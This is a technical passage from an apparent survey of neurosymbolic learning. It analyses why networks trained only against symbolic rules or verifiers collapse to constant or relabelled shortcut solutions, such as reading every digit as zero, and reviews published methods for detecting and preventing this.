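The central theorem is that once the legal evidence exceeds one half, further training with small enough steps can't change any label. To change a label, the network would have to pass through a point where the label's two values are equally probable. With the other labels fixed, at most one of those values can satisfy the constraints, so the legal evidence at that point is at most one half. Small enough steps never lower the evidence, so the network can't reach that point.

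The theorem applies to the all-zero solution of binary addition, because any two valid equations differ in at least two digits. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) uses related reasoning, noting that a neurosymbolic loss reaches its minimum only when the network gives some symbols definite values. The theorem's threshold is strict, however, because the legal evidence covers all the training examples jointly. With 1,000 separate equations, each would have to pass with a probability of about 99.93%. Recovery is impossible after the point the theorem identifies, and may already be impossible well before it.

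Gao and Jiang tested the theorem on 24 photographs of birds and cats in six groups of four, where the only label was the number of cats in each group. These counts fit 9,216 possible labellings of the photographs. The researchers trained the last layer 96 times, varying the photographs, the starting weights and how the gradient updated the network. Every run satisfied all the counts, but 93 mislabelled at least one photograph. From the point where the legal evidence first exceeded one half, they continued each run in three ways, including one that would have led to a different labelling if used from the start. None of the 288 continuations changed a label.

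### Failure when only the correct labels fit

A second experiment by Gao and Jiang removed the ambiguity. Each of 256 photographs belonged to one same-class pair, whose count determined both labels, and to eight mixed pairs of one bird and one cat. Only the true labels satisfied all the counts. But if the network has the classes reversed, its labels for a mixed pair still give the correct count, so the mixed pairs reinforce the mistake and only the same-class pairs correct it.

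The outcome depended on the weight given to the mixed pairs. At 90%, all 96 random starts ended with every label correct. At 98%, 25 of the 96 ended with every label wrong, even though the reversed labels broke the constraint for every same-class pair. Gao and Jiang prove that training can get stuck this way once the weight passes 2√2−2, or about 83%, and that below this value it succeeds from any start. Temporarily lowering the weight to 80% corrected all 25 failed runs.

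Training can fail to find the correct solution even when it is the only one that satisfies the rule, so someone who only analyzed which symbol maps satisfy the rule would have wrongly judged this task safe. This may also help explain why neurosymbolic methods sometimes fail on sorting, where a network can't pass the consistency check by giving every input the same symbol.

The theory assumes fixed features and updates that use all the data at once. To check a more ordinary setting, Gao and Jiang trained whole networks, already pre-trained on other photographs, on groups of four pictures with one, two or three cats. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, satisfied all the counts in all 32 runs, and plain stochastic gradient descent did so in 28 of 32. From the same starting point, the two methods never learned the same labels, and they typically disagreed on 90 of 1,024 pictures. The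 settings for that comparison were chosen partly because they produced more labelling errors, and with other learning rates the typical disagreement fell to 30 pictures. In the other four runs of plain stochastic gradient descent, the network put every test picture in the same class. This wasn't a shortcut, because a constant answer gives each group either no cats or four, which violates every count.

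### Whether initial bias causes the collapse

Jia and colleagues state that biased early predictions lead a network to explore only a few symbols, and give the all-zero solution as an example. They report no experiment that varies the initial bias, and a search found no such experiment on networks trained with a verifier. The evidence for each part of the argument comes from a different setting: untrained networks are measurably biased, the bias slows training with labels, and pseudo-labels can make errors persist. These results and the calculation above suggest, but do not show directly, that initial bias makes a network trained with a verifier more likely to collapse.

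The closest experiment varies a network's pre-training. *Neural Feature-Adaptation for Symbolic Predictions Using Pre-Training and Semantic Loss* (2022) reports that a network trained on whole images with semantic loss alone could predict the final answer well while learning the wrong features. Partial pre-training improved the features, and the gain depended on the quality of the pre-training. But better pre-training changes far more than the balance of the network's initial predictions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of bias.

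Some scores in Jia and colleagues' addition experiments suggest that chance at the start of training matters. They tested two versions of abductive learning, WSABL and Ground ABL. Ground ABL prepares the valid readings in advance.

| Base | Ground ABL (%) | WSABL (%) | All-zero network, calculated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.50 | 46.16 | 56.25 |
| 3 | 42.00 | 99.50 | 41.67 |
| 4 | 98.25 | 38.00 | 34.38 |
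| 5 | 26.00 | 26.00 | 30.00 |
| 6 | 30.25 | 30.25 | 27.08 |
| 7 | 25.25 | 24.50 | 25.00 |
| 8 | 25.75 | 25.75 | 23.44 |
| 9 | 24.00 | 24.00 | 22.22 |
| 10 | 20.25 | 20.25 | 21.25 |

In five bases the two methods have identical scores, which would be very unlikely unless both gave the same constant answer on the same test pictures. If the test set contained only a few hundred pictures, the scores are close enough to the calculated values for that answer to be 0. In base 3 WSABL succeeded and Ground ABL failed, and in base 4 the reverse happened. The addition rule does not explain this reversal, but different random starts could. In base 2, both scores are closer to 43.75%, the score of a network that reads every picture as 1, than to the score of one that reads every picture as 0. The calculation predicts this for a start above one half, but two scores are too few to confirm it.

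A direct test would take little compute. An experimenter could train many copies of one small network on binary addition, shift the input data to vary γ, and record which digit each copy predicts most often before the first update. If the calculation is right, strongly biased networks that train on the best-scoring equation should collapse to 0 when they start out predicting mostly 0 and get stuck on 1 when they start out predicting mostly 1. With semantic loss, both groups should drift towards 0.

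## How to detect a collapsed solution

A network that reads every picture as 0 has zero loss on unlabelled addition and satisfies the verifier on every equation, so neither the loss nor the pass rate reveals the collapse. A network that has learned the digits usually has a lower pass rate because it still misreads some handwriting, so choosing between the two by pass rate would usually favour the collapsed one. Jia and colleagues report that one version of Verification Learning read 98.28% of digits correctly in base 10. If its errors were independent, it would have read all four digits correctly in about 93% of equations, and most of the others would fail the check.

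Only the correct map and the all-zero map satisfy the addition rule on every equation, so a low pass rate shows that the network has learned neither. A high pass rate needs further checks. For an if-then rule, these include splitting the pass rate by which part of the rule was true.

### Checks that need no labels

The simplest check is to count how often the network predicts each symbol. If all pairs of addends are equally common, the true digits in decimal equations are 21.25% zeros, 18.75% ones and 7.5% of each other digit. Zeros and ones are more common because the carry is always zero or one. A collapsed network predicts 100% zeros.

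The count also reveals less extreme mergers. If a network classifies two of the ten digits as the same digit, at least one digit never appears in its predictions. On a chessboard with six equally common piece types, a network that classifies everything except knights as queens would predict 83% queens and 17% knights. WSABL's accuracy on the chess task suggests that it merged pieces, and this count would show whether it did.

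Counting how often the network predicts each digit can miss a relabelling, since swapping two equally common digits leaves the frequencies unchanged. The count is also much less useful if training pushes the predictions towards the expected frequencies, as Verification Learning does.

A second check is whether the predictions depend on the pictures at all. Write *p*(*x*) for the ten probabilities that the network gives for picture *x*, and *p̄* for their average over all pictures. Entropy, written *H*, measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is zero when one digit has a probability of one, and ln 10, or about 2.30, when all ten are equally likely. The quantity

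$$I = H(\bar p) - \text{average of } H(p(x))$$

is zero only if the network gives the same probabilities for every picture. For a network that reads decimal equations correctly and with certainty, it is about 2.20. It also catches a failure that average probabilities miss. A network that gives every digit a probability of 10% for every picture looks perfectly balanced on average, but *I* is zero.

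A high value of *I* doesn't show that the network has learned the digits, because the network could be sorting the pictures by the thickness of the pen stroke. A network that has access to the position of each picture could also output 1+2=03 for every equation. Its predictions would then contain four different digits and *I* would be well above zero, so both checks have to treat each position separately.

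If the network sees the whole equation, you can also test for collapse by swapping the first two pictures. The equation stays true because *a*+*b*=*b*+*a*, and a network that reads the pictures should swap its first two answers. A collapsed network that always outputs 1+2=03 will give the same output as before.

### A small labelled sample

With a few labels, a confusion matrix can help identify which shortcut the network has learned. The matrix has a row for each true symbol and a column for each predicted symbol, and each cell counts how often that combination occurred. A constant solution puts all the counts in one column. A merger puts the counts from two rows in the same column, and a relabelling puts each row's counts in a separate column, but not the correct one.

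If a network has learned one of the maps that satisfy the rules, a few labels are enough to identify which one. Takemura and colleagues study the related problem of using labels to pick out the intended map. With *r* symbols and *k* shortcuts, this takes at least log*ᵣ*(*k*+1) labels, rounded up, because each label has only *r* possible values. Unlabelled addition has one shortcut, so one labelled picture is enough, as long as it doesn't show a 0, which the shortcut and the intended map both read correctly. MNIST-EvenOdd with labelled sums has 35 shortcuts, so it needs at least two labels. Two are enough if one is even and the other odd, because in each column of equations the reading of one digit determines the other four.

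Real networks make scattered errors as well, so a practical sample needs several pictures of each symbol. In base 10, ten pictures per digit would take only 100 labels. Averaging the accuracy of each symbol is also better than averaging over all pictures, because a network that always answers with the same digit then scores exactly 10%, however common that digit is.

### Comparing accuracy with a constant answer

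Published results often give only an overall accuracy, but even that is useful when compared with the score of a network that always gives the same answer. On addition, DeepProbLog's published scores are within three percentage points of the all-zero value, (*B*+7)/(8*B*), in every base *B*. In base 10, it scored 21.47%, and the all-zero value is 21.25%.

The match suggests collapse but can't prove it, because different networks can have the same accuracy. In base 3, a network that reads every 0 correctly but swaps 1 and 2 also scores 41.67%. A confusion matrix would distinguish this network from one that always predicts 0.

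This ambiguity matters for one of Verification Learning's results. Jia and colleagues tested two scores for ranking valid sequences. The independent score is the product of the symbol probabilities. The combined score also depends on how many of the network's best guesses a sequence keeps. They reported accuracy with and without test-time correction, which replaces an invalid prediction with the highest-scoring valid one.

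| Base | Always 0, calculated (%) | Independent score (%) | Independent, corrected (%) | Combined score (%) | Combined, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.25 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 3 | 41.67 | 41.38 | 49.83 | 99.88 | 100.00 |
| 4 | 34.38 | 99.50 | 100.00 | 99.75 | 100.00 |
| 5 | 30.00 | 99.80 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 6 | 27.08 | 99.65 | 100.00 | 99.75 | 100.00 |
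| 7 | 25.00 | 99.19 | 100.00 | 99.00 | 99.95 |
| 8 | 23.44 | 70.70 | 69.20 | 99.25 | 100.00 |
| 9 | 22.22 | 98.73 | 99.95 | 97.75 | 100.00 |
| 10 | 21.25 | 98.28 | 100.00 | 48.80 | 51.40 |

Before correction, 15 of the 18 scores are above 97%, which no constant answer could reach. This is strong evidence that a network can learn digits from the addition rule without labels. The other three scores still need explaining, especially because the two versions fail in different bases.

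The independent score was 41.38% in base 3, very close to the all-zero value, and 99.50% in base 4. In base 3, the correction raised accuracy by more than eight percentage points, which is evidence against a collapse to all zeros. An all-zero prediction already satisfies the verifier, so the correction would have left it unchanged. If the scores before and after correction come from the same trained network, and the correction used the same probabilities as the original prediction, many of the network's predictions must have been invalid.

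A network that swapped 1 and 2 would produce invalid predictions, since 1+1=02 would become 2+2=01. But correcting them with as few digit changes as possible would raise accuracy only to 44.4%, short of the reported 49.83%. Neither explanation fits completely, and a confusion matrix would have shown what happened.

The scores of 70.70% in base 8 and 48.80% in base 10 are far above the all-zero values, so these networks did not collapse completely. The base 8 score is close to what a network would get if it misread every 1 and one of the digits from 2 to 7 (70.3%), or if it misread three of the digits from 2 to 7 (71.9%). Jia and colleagues don't report the spread over runs, so 48.80% could be the score of one half-successful network or an average over successful and collapsed ones.

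### How the accuracy was calculated

The constant baseline depends on what the experimenter counts. In base 10, always predicting 0 scores 21.25% over all four pictures but 10% over the two addends. It scores 1% if an equation counts as correct only when all four digits are right. So DeepProbLog's 21.47% here and the 10% that Sansone and Manhaeve measured on separate test digits can reflect the same failure.

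Jia and colleagues call their figures symbol recognition accuracy. That is consistent with a count over individual pictures, but it doesn't show whether all four positions have equal weight. The close match with DeepProbLog in most bases suggests they do.

The size of the test set determines how close a match to expect. All nine of Ground ABL's addition scores are multiples of 0.25, as they would be with 400 test pictures, or 100 equations. In random samples of that size, the share of zeros typically differs from its expected value by about two percentage points. Ground ABL's 30.25% in base 6 is therefore compatible with always predicting 0, which has an expected score of 27.08%. Anyone with access to the test set can avoid this uncertainty by counting its zeros.

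It also helps to compare a network's score with what every constant prediction would get, including constants that break the rule. NeurASP scored 7.63% on decimal addition, which is worse than random guessing but close to the 7.5% that a network would get by always predicting the same digit from 2 to 9. No such prediction passes the check, so if the network did make one, it was stuck and had not found a shortcut. DeepStochLog's scores match the all-zero value almost exactly in bases 2 and 10, but in base 6 it scored 34.02%, about seven points more than any constant is expected to get, so it had probably learned a little about the digits there.

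On string matching, constant answers and random guessing have the same expected accuracy, but identical scores across methods are another clue for telling them apart. DeepStochLog, Ground ABL and WSABL all scored 16.68% with six symbols and 14.28% with seven. Three networks guessing at random would probably not match to two decimal places, so constant answers are more likely.

Identical scores can also come from mistakes in a table. NeurASP's scores with two and three symbols are 53.66% and 36.07% on both addition and chess, which are unrelated tasks. DeepProbLog scored 49.46% on chess with both two and five piece types, though a constant answer would get about 20% with five. Copying errors seem the most likely explanation, so a single matching number is weak evidence of collapse without the underlying predictions.

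### Listing shortcuts before training

Researchers can look for shortcuts before training a network by listing every symbol map that satisfies the rules. Takemura and colleagues do this with answer set programming, in which the user describes a problem as logical statements and a solver finds all the solutions.

For unlabelled addition in base 10, the description has three parts:

- Each of the ten true digits has exactly one predicted digit.
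- For each equation *a*+*b*=(*c*₁*c*₀) in the data, the solver rejects any map for which α(*a*)+α(*b*) differs from 10α(*c*₁)+α(*c*₀).
- The solver leaves out the correct map, so anything it still finds is a shortcut.

With all the equations included, the solver would return only the all-zero map. It doesn't have to try all 10¹⁰ maps, because each statement rules out many at once.

Takemura and colleagues' standard procedure also requires each predicted digit to correspond to exactly one true digit. This constraint hides any solution that maps several true digits to the same prediction, including the one that maps every digit to zero. It is a single line in their published code, and anyone checking for collapse has to remove it.

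*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* provides a tool called countrss, which uses automated reasoning to check whether a task has shortcuts and count them. According to Takemura and colleagues, the tool first generates every possible combination of true symbols. MNIST-Half has only 3,125 combinations by their count, but a task with 18 symbols of three values each has about 387 million, too many for this approach.

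Their own method took less than a second on each of eight tasks, partly because it stopped after 10,000 maps, a limit it reached on four tasks, and partly because on the larger tasks it used only two to eight invented examples in place of the real training data. Since further examples can only remove maps, a result of zero shortcuts also holds for the full data. But a result of 10,000 or more is weak evidence about the full data, which might exclude most of those maps.

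The limit can also hide collapse, because a constant map might not be among the first 10,000 solutions. The user can search for constant maps directly by adding the condition that all predicted symbols are equal. If the network's output can depend on a picture's position, the description also needs a separate map for each position. Otherwise the solver will miss solutions such as always answering 1+2=03.

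He and Li (2025), in *A learnability analysis on neuro-symbolic learning*, prove that a task is learnable if and only if the constraint problem derived from it has a unique solution. For other tasks, the expected error with unlimited data depends on how much the solutions disagree, so the number of shortcuts is a poor measure of the harm they can do. Unlabelled decimal addition has just one shortcut, but that shortcut misreads 78.75% of the pictures. Even when the solution is unique, training may not find it, as Gao and Jiang's experiment with reversed labels showed.

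### Comparing several trained networks

Another check that needs no labels is to train the same network several times and compare the results. If two networks satisfy the rules but classify the same picture differently, at least one is wrong. In principle, this should be better at exposing relabellings than constant solutions, because different runs can swap symbols differently, whereas runs that collapse to a constant on addition all predict 0.

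In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025), van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues trained a network 20 times on pairs of pictures showing 0 or 1, with a label for whether the two digits differed. All 20 runs learned to predict the label, but 11 of them read 0 as 1 and 1 as 0. If each run is equally likely to learn the correct or the swapped reading, five runs will all agree only about 6% of the time, so training a small group of networks will usually reveal the ambiguity.

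On addition, complete agreement between runs can be falsely reassuring if training collapses often, because collapsed runs all predict 0. If each run collapses with probability *q*, independently of the others, then *n* runs all collapse with probability *qⁿ*. Five runs would all collapse about 3% of the time if *q* is 50%, but about 59% of the time if *q* is 90%.

Jia and colleagues tested two abductive learning methods. Comparing the two methods' predictions would have exposed the collapse in base 3, where only WSABL succeeded, but probably not in the five bases where both methods had identical low scores.

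The argument therefore works for addition only because 0 is the one constant that satisfies the rule. The string-matching verifier accepts every constant, so two collapsed networks could predict different characters and disagree on every picture. Conversely, a relabelling would go undetected if something in the data or the network led every run to the same relabelling.

### Training networks to disagree

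*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* trains an ensemble of networks to disagree, rather than leaving disagreement to chance. Each member has to predict the labels correctly, and an additional training term pushes its symbol probabilities away from the ensemble's average. The ensemble's final prediction is a weighted average of its members' probabilities.

The paper uses the driving task as an example, where pedestrians and red lights both mean "stop". One network might classify both as red lights, and another might classify both as pedestrians. Each is completely confident, but their average gives the two classes equal probability while remaining certain about green lights. Both networks merge symbols, so ensembles can detect mergers as well as relabellings, as long as the symbols can merge in more than one way.

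On unlabelled addition, only the all-zero map and the correct map satisfy the rule. If one member of a BEARS ensemble collapsed to all zeros, the pressure to disagree would push the others towards reading the digits. Averaging an all-zero network with a correct one would then split the probability between 0 and 7 for a picture of a 7, and give 0 with certainty only for a picture of a 0. This could both expose the collapse and recover the correct reading, but only if training reaches the correct map. Published tests of BEARS don't show whether it would, because BEARS was designed for tasks with labelled results, and those labels normally rule out a constant answer.

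### Uncertainty within a single network

A single network can also represent several possible readings, but most neurosymbolic networks can't do this properly because they predict each symbol independently. Suppose two pictures are labeled as showing different binary digits, and the readings (0, 1) and (1, 0) are equally plausible. To reflect this, the network would have to give 0 and 1 a probability of one half each in both positions. But it would then also give (0, 0) and (1, 1) a combined probability of one half, although neither fits the label. Training therefore pushes the network toward just one of the two valid readings.

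In the same study, van Krieken and colleagues avoided this problem with a network that takes both pictures as input and has one output for each of the four combinations. They trained it to give equal probability to every combination consistent with the label. When the digits differed, it gave (0, 1) and (1, 0) half the probability each, which correctly reflects that the labels don't distinguish between them.

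The same training would make the network completely uncertain about the addends in unlabelled addition, even though the rule leaves only two possible maps for a network that reads one picture at a time. Every example has the same label, "valid", and 100 equations are consistent with it, so the loss is lowest when the network gives each equation a probability of 1% whatever the pictures show. The loss treats each equation separately, so it doesn't use the constraint that identifies the digits, which is that the same map has to work for all the equations.

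van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, represent uncertainty by predicting symbols in steps. The model starts with all symbols hidden and reveals them gradually, and each new prediction takes into account the symbols it has already revealed. If it first reads one picture as 0, it can then read the other as 1, so it can produce both (0, 1) and (1, 0) without the invalid combinations. Training also includes an entropy term that encourages the model to cover all the readings consistent with a label.

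The experiment compared two versions of this model with DeepProbLog and BEARS. The conditional version computes entropy only over readings that fit the label, while the unconditional version uses all readings. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence in its symbols and how often they are correct, so lower is better. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Digits correct, MNIST-Half | Calibration error, MNIST-Half | Digits correct, MNIST-EvenOdd | Calibration error, MNIST-EvenOdd |
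|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 42.76 | 69.40 | 0.40 | 81.04 |
| BEARS with DeepProbLog | 43.26 | 36.81 | 0.48 | 28.82 |
| Diffusion, unconditional | 79.41 | 37.93 | 0.36 | 20.91 |
| Diffusion, conditional | 71.16 | 4.62 | 20.33 | 2.62 |

BEARS hardly changed the number of correct digits, but it greatly reduced the confidence in the wrong ones. On MNIST-EvenOdd almost every digit was wrong, so the calibration error is roughly the average confidence, about 81% for DeepProbLog and 29% for BEARS. The MNIST-Half result also supports the claim that ensembles can expose mergers. Both shortcuts on that dataset merge digits, at least for a network that reads one picture at a time, yet BEARS cut the calibration error almost in half.

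The conditional diffusion model classified 20.33% of the digits correctly on MNIST-EvenOdd. The labelled sums allow six readings of each digit, so a model that predicted each equally often would be right about 17% of the time. Most of the improvement could therefore come from spreading predictions over the possible readings, not from partly learning the digits. An uncertainty-aware model should spread its predictions this way when the data can't identify the digits.

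The unconditional version was much less well calibrated, so the benefit depends heavily on how training computes the entropy. Van Krieken and colleagues also found that the weights of the loss terms were critical. The sampled version of their method, used when exact calculation would take too long, needs an output with several parts, such as the separate digits of a sum, so that a partly correct guess provides a training signal. A verifier returns only true or false, so a guess with three correct digits out of four gets the same result as one with none. The sampled version is therefore a poor fit for learning from a verifier alone, particularly with rules that almost every sequence breaks.

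## Preventing collapse by controlling how often each symbol is predicted

A network that reads every picture as 0 satisfies the addition rule but predicts far too many zeros. Training can discourage this by placing a requirement on the predictions as a group, for example that they vary or that each symbol appears about as often as expected. Stewart and Ermon (2017), in *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, gave an early account of both the problem and this kind of remedy. They trained networks on three tasks using only physical or logical rules, and used labels only to evaluate the results.

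### Three rules and the guards they needed

In the first task, a network estimated the height of a thrown pillow in each frame of a video. Gravity accelerates every falling object equally, so the heights over time form a parabola of known curvature. For every five frames, the training procedure fitted such a parabola to the network's estimates, and the loss was the total distance between the estimates and the curve.

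This rule needed no safeguard against collapse, because predicting a constant height gives a flat line and the rule requires a curve. By the paper's formula, any constant prediction has a loss of about 0.78 per five frames. After training on 65 throws, the network's estimates had a 90.1% correlation with the true heights in new frames, compared with 94.5% for a network trained on labels.

The second task was to find the horizontal position of a man walking across the picture. The rule was that he moves at a constant speed, so his positions over five frames should lie on a straight line. A network that outputs the same position in every frame also satisfies this rule, with a speed of zero. Stewart and Ermon found that training always led to this constant solution without a safeguard against it.

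They added two terms to the loss. The first rewards a larger standard deviation among the five positions, which is zero if the network gives the same answer for all of them. The network could increase this reward without limit by scaling up its positions, so the second term penalises positions below 0 or above 10.

The weights were 0.6 for the spread and 0.8 for the range. Suppose the network places the man at 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10. Stretching this path to end at 11 would increase the reward for spread by about 0.2 but add a penalty of 0.8 for leaving the range, so training settles on paths that start and end near the edges of the range.

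With both terms, the correlation with the true positions was 95.4%. The researchers fitted a separate scale and offset to each walk before measuring this, so the figure doesn't show that the network located people consistently across scenes. The network trained on labels scored 80.5%, probably because it overfitted the 11 walks in the data.

The guard also depends on the network seeing one frame at a time. A network that saw all five frames together could output 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 for every walk, which satisfies the rule and both added terms.

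### Why Peach and Mario needed three terms

The third task used pictures of up to four video-game characters, in which Mario appears whenever Peach does. One network had to detect Peach and another had to detect Mario, using the rule "if Peach is present, so is Mario". The networks could satisfy this rule by reporting both characters in every picture or by never reporting Peach.

Stewart and Ermon added three terms, computed over batches of 16 pictures. The first penalises a network if its answer changes when the picture is flipped, so that the answer depends on which characters are present, not where they stand. The second rewards each network for giving different answers to different pictures. The third, an entropy term, is meant to make the three permitted combinations (both characters, Mario alone, neither) about equally common. Training failed if any of the three terms was missing.

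The spread and entropy terms block different shortcuts. If both networks learned to detect Peach, their answers would vary from picture to picture and always satisfy the rule, but they would never predict "Mario alone", which the entropy term penalises. The spread term penalises networks that give each combination a probability of one third for every picture. Their predictions would be perfectly balanced, but they wouldn't use the pictures.

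The entropy term's printed formula probably contains a sign error. For each permitted combination *v*, it averages

$$\left(\Pr[v] - \tfrac13 + \left(\tfrac13 - \mu_v\right)\right)^2$$

over the batch, where μᵥ is the share of pictures for which *v* is the most probable combination. The two thirds cancel, which leaves (Pr[*v*]−μᵥ)². This is zero for networks that report both characters with certainty in every picture, which is the shortcut the term should prevent. If the inner bracket is subtracted instead of added, a combination that comes up too often gets a target below one third, and the constant answer has a high cost.

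The networks could still satisfy the rule and the added terms with a relabelling in which the second network reported Mario correctly when Peach was present and incorrectly when she was absent. To prevent this, the researchers made each network base its answer on one small region of the picture, and kept the Mario network away from the region where the other had found Peach. A single region can show that Mario is present, but not that he is absent from the rest of the picture. The trained networks described all 128 test pictures correctly.

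### Why confidence alone is not enough

Rewarding confident predictions pushes a biased network towards the all-zero network, which is as confident as a network can be. A network that has learned the digits is usually confident too, so confidence alone doesn't show that a network has learned them. Suppose a network gives 0 a probability of 0.3 and every other digit about 0.078, whatever the picture shows. Training it to lower the entropy of its predictions raises the probability of 0 and lowers all the others.

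Bridle, Heading and MacKay, in *Unsupervised Classifiers, Mutual Information and 'Phantom Targets'*, proposed combining confidence with balance in the early 1990s. They maximise the mutual information *I* between inputs and predicted classes, the same quantity used earlier to detect collapse. It equals the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. The first term is largest when the network uses all classes equally often, which they call fairness. The second is smallest when each prediction is certain, which they call firmness. Either is easy to achieve alone, since the all-zero network is perfectly firm and a network that gives every digit 10% for every picture is perfectly fair.

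Training a network to make confident predictions and use all classes equally often doesn't guarantee useful classes. When Bridle and colleagues trained a ten-class classifier this way on 30 points from a single round cloud, it divided the cloud into regions with roughly equal numbers of points, although the data contained no groups. They warn that a flexible network can maximise the objective with any confident, even split of the data.

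The addition rule excludes splits such as sorting the digits by pen stroke, because equations read that way would rarely add up. The balance term complements the rule by penalising the constant answer, which satisfies the rule. But this balance term has the wrong target for addition. *I* is highest only when the network predicts all ten digits equally often, which a network that reads decimal equations perfectly doesn't do.

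### Matching known output statistics

If the trainer knows how often each output should occur, training can aim for those frequencies instead of equal ones. It can also use more detailed statistics, such as which symbols tend to follow one another. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Unsupervised Learning of Predictors from Unpaired Input-Output Samples*, tried this on a task like breaking a simple cipher. The correct output was a sequence of four kinds of symbol with known transition probabilities, and the input was the same sequence after a fixed, unknown substitution. Training rewarded output sequences that were probable under the known statistics.

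The correct solution scored best, but training easily got stuck in solutions that ignored the input and scored almost as well. Chen and colleagues escaped these by adding a second model that had to reconstruct each input from the predicted symbol. A network that always outputs the same symbol makes reconstruction impossible. With a large weight on reconstruction, training came very close to the solution found with labels.

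A follow-up, *Unsupervised Sequence Classification using Sequential Output Statistics* (2017), traces the problem to the direction in which the loss function compares predictions with the known statistics. Applying both directions to single digits shows the difference. Here, *P*ⱼ is the expected frequency of digit *j*, and *p̄*ⱼ is how often the network predicts it.

| Score (higher is better) | All-zero network | Perfect network |
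|---|---|---|
| Sum of *p̄*ⱼ ln *P*ⱼ | −1.55 | −2.20 |
| Sum of *P*ⱼ ln *p̄*ⱼ | −∞ | −2.20 |

The first score measures only how common the predicted digits are, so predicting the most common digit every time maximizes it. The second depends on whether each expected digit appears among the predictions, and it falls without limit as any of them disappears. The paper calls the first kind of score mode-seeking and the second coverage-seeking, and it uses the second.

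The statistics can be hard to write down for complicated outputs such as human poses. *Adversarial Constraint Learning for Structured Prediction* (Ren, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) replaces them with a simulator and a second network, the discriminator. The simulator produces realistic outputs without matching inputs. The discriminator learns to distinguish these outputs from the main network's predictions, while the main network learns to make predictions that the discriminator can't distinguish from them.

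One test of the method used a video of a swinging pendulum and simulated swings of roughly the right period. A constant prediction would fail because the discriminator could easily distinguish it from a swing. The main network processed each frame separately, so it couldn't memorise a realistic swing either. Its predictions had a correlation of 96.3% with the pendulum's true position, compared with 96.6% for a network trained on a handwritten rule.

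For addition, the simulator could be a list of valid equations. The discriminator would soon detect a network that produced only 0+0=00, even though that equation is valid.

### Distribution alignment with some labels

The methods so far add a loss term with a weight that someone has to choose. *ReMixMatch* (Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) instead adjusts the training targets directly, in a step called distribution alignment. The method is semi-supervised and uses the network's own predictions as targets for the unlabelled pictures.

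One method keeps a running average of the network's predictions on unlabelled pictures over the last 128 batches. Before using a prediction as a target, it multiplies the probability of each class by the class's expected frequency, divides it by its running average, and rescales the results to sum to one. If a class should make up 10% of the data but the network has been predicting it 20% of the time, its probability is halved before the rescaling. The expected frequencies come from the labelled pictures, since equal frequencies would be wrong for many data sets.

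On CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, removing the alignment raised the error from 5.94% to 7.28%, though this comparison used only one choice of labelled pictures. The alignment also kept the overall predicted class frequencies closer to the true ones throughout training. But with only 40 labels, Berthelot and colleagues found that the network collapsed despite the alignment unless it also learned to predict how far a picture had been rotated. With 250 labels, removing this extra task raised the error by only 0.14 percentage points.

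### Verification Learning's formula

Verification Learning uses the same idea without any labels. Write *g*ᵢⱼ for the probability that the network gives symbol *j* at position *i*, *l* for the length of the sequence and *P*ⱼ for the expected frequency of the symbol. Jia and colleagues replace each probability as follows:

$$g_{ij} \;\leftarrow\; \frac{l\,P_j\,g_{ij}}{\sum_{k=1}^{l} g_{kj}}.$$

The denominator adds up the symbol's probabilities over all positions, so dividing it by *l* gives the symbol's average. The formula therefore multiplies each probability by the ratio of expected to average frequency, as ReMixMatch does. It leaves out the final rescaling, so the results can exceed one. This doesn't affect which valid sequence scores best, because rescaling would change the product of probabilities by the same factor for every sequence.

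For an input-independent network, *g*ᵢⱼ has the same value *q*ⱼ at every position, and the formula gives

$$\frac{l\,P_j\,q_j}{l\,q_j} = P_j.$$

The result equals the expected frequency, whatever *q*ⱼ was. Alignment therefore removes the initial bias completely, so an untrained network that strongly favours 7 becomes identical to one that strongly favours 0.

Controlling how often each symbol is predicted can also recover information from a network that has almost collapsed. Suppose a network gives 0 a probability of 0.99 for every picture, but gives 1 a probability of 0.003 for pictures of a 1 and 0.001 for pictures of a 0. Suppose also that the next equation is 0+1=01 and that *P* contains the true digit frequencies.

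| Reading | Score before alignment | Score after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0+0=00 | 0.96 | 0.0020 |
| 0+1=01 | 0.000009 | 0.0036 |

Alignment changes the pseudo-label from 0+0=00, which would reinforce the collapse, to the correct reading. The formula depends only on the ratio between a symbol's probabilities in different pictures, so a difference between 0.001 and 0.003 counts as much as one between 0.1 and 0.3.

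If the network gives exactly the same probabilities for every picture, the outcome depends on *P* alone. With the true frequencies, the best-scoring valid equation is 0+0=00, because 0 is the most common digit. It scores 28% higher than the next best, 0+1=01 and 1+0=01. A fully collapsed network would therefore still train on zeros and stay collapsed. With equal frequencies, all 100 valid equations have the same score, so even tiny differences between pictures can determine which equation becomes the pseudo-label.

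### What exact alignment excludes

For a network that reads one picture at a time, only the correct map and the all-zero map satisfy the addition rule. Requiring the final network to predict each digit exactly as often as it occurs excludes the all-zero map, because only 21.25% of the digits in decimal equations are zeros.

On any task, the same requirement excludes every map that merges symbols, because such a map leaves at least one symbol unused. Jia and colleagues therefore expect a chess network to distinguish rooks and bishops from queens, even though the attack rule allows it to merge them.

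How much alignment helps depends on what input the network receives. The next table takes the counts of passing maps for decimal addition and adds the requirement that every digit have its correct overall frequency.

| What the network can use | Maps that pass the rule | Maps that also match the frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| One picture, without its position | 2 | 1 |
| One picture and its position | 101 | 1 |
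| All four pictures together | 10²⁰⁰ | At least 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ |

With positions, 100 of the 101 possibilities always output one fixed equation. A fixed equation contains at most four different digits, so none of these 100 possibilities can match the frequencies of all ten digits.

A network that takes the whole equation as input can pair each true equation with a different valid one, for example by outputting 3+4=07 whenever the input is 9+8=17. There are 100! such pairings, or about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷. Each pairing uses every valid equation once, so it reproduces the correct frequency of every digit in every position. Alignment can't detect any of them, so it is important to use a network that processes one picture at a time.

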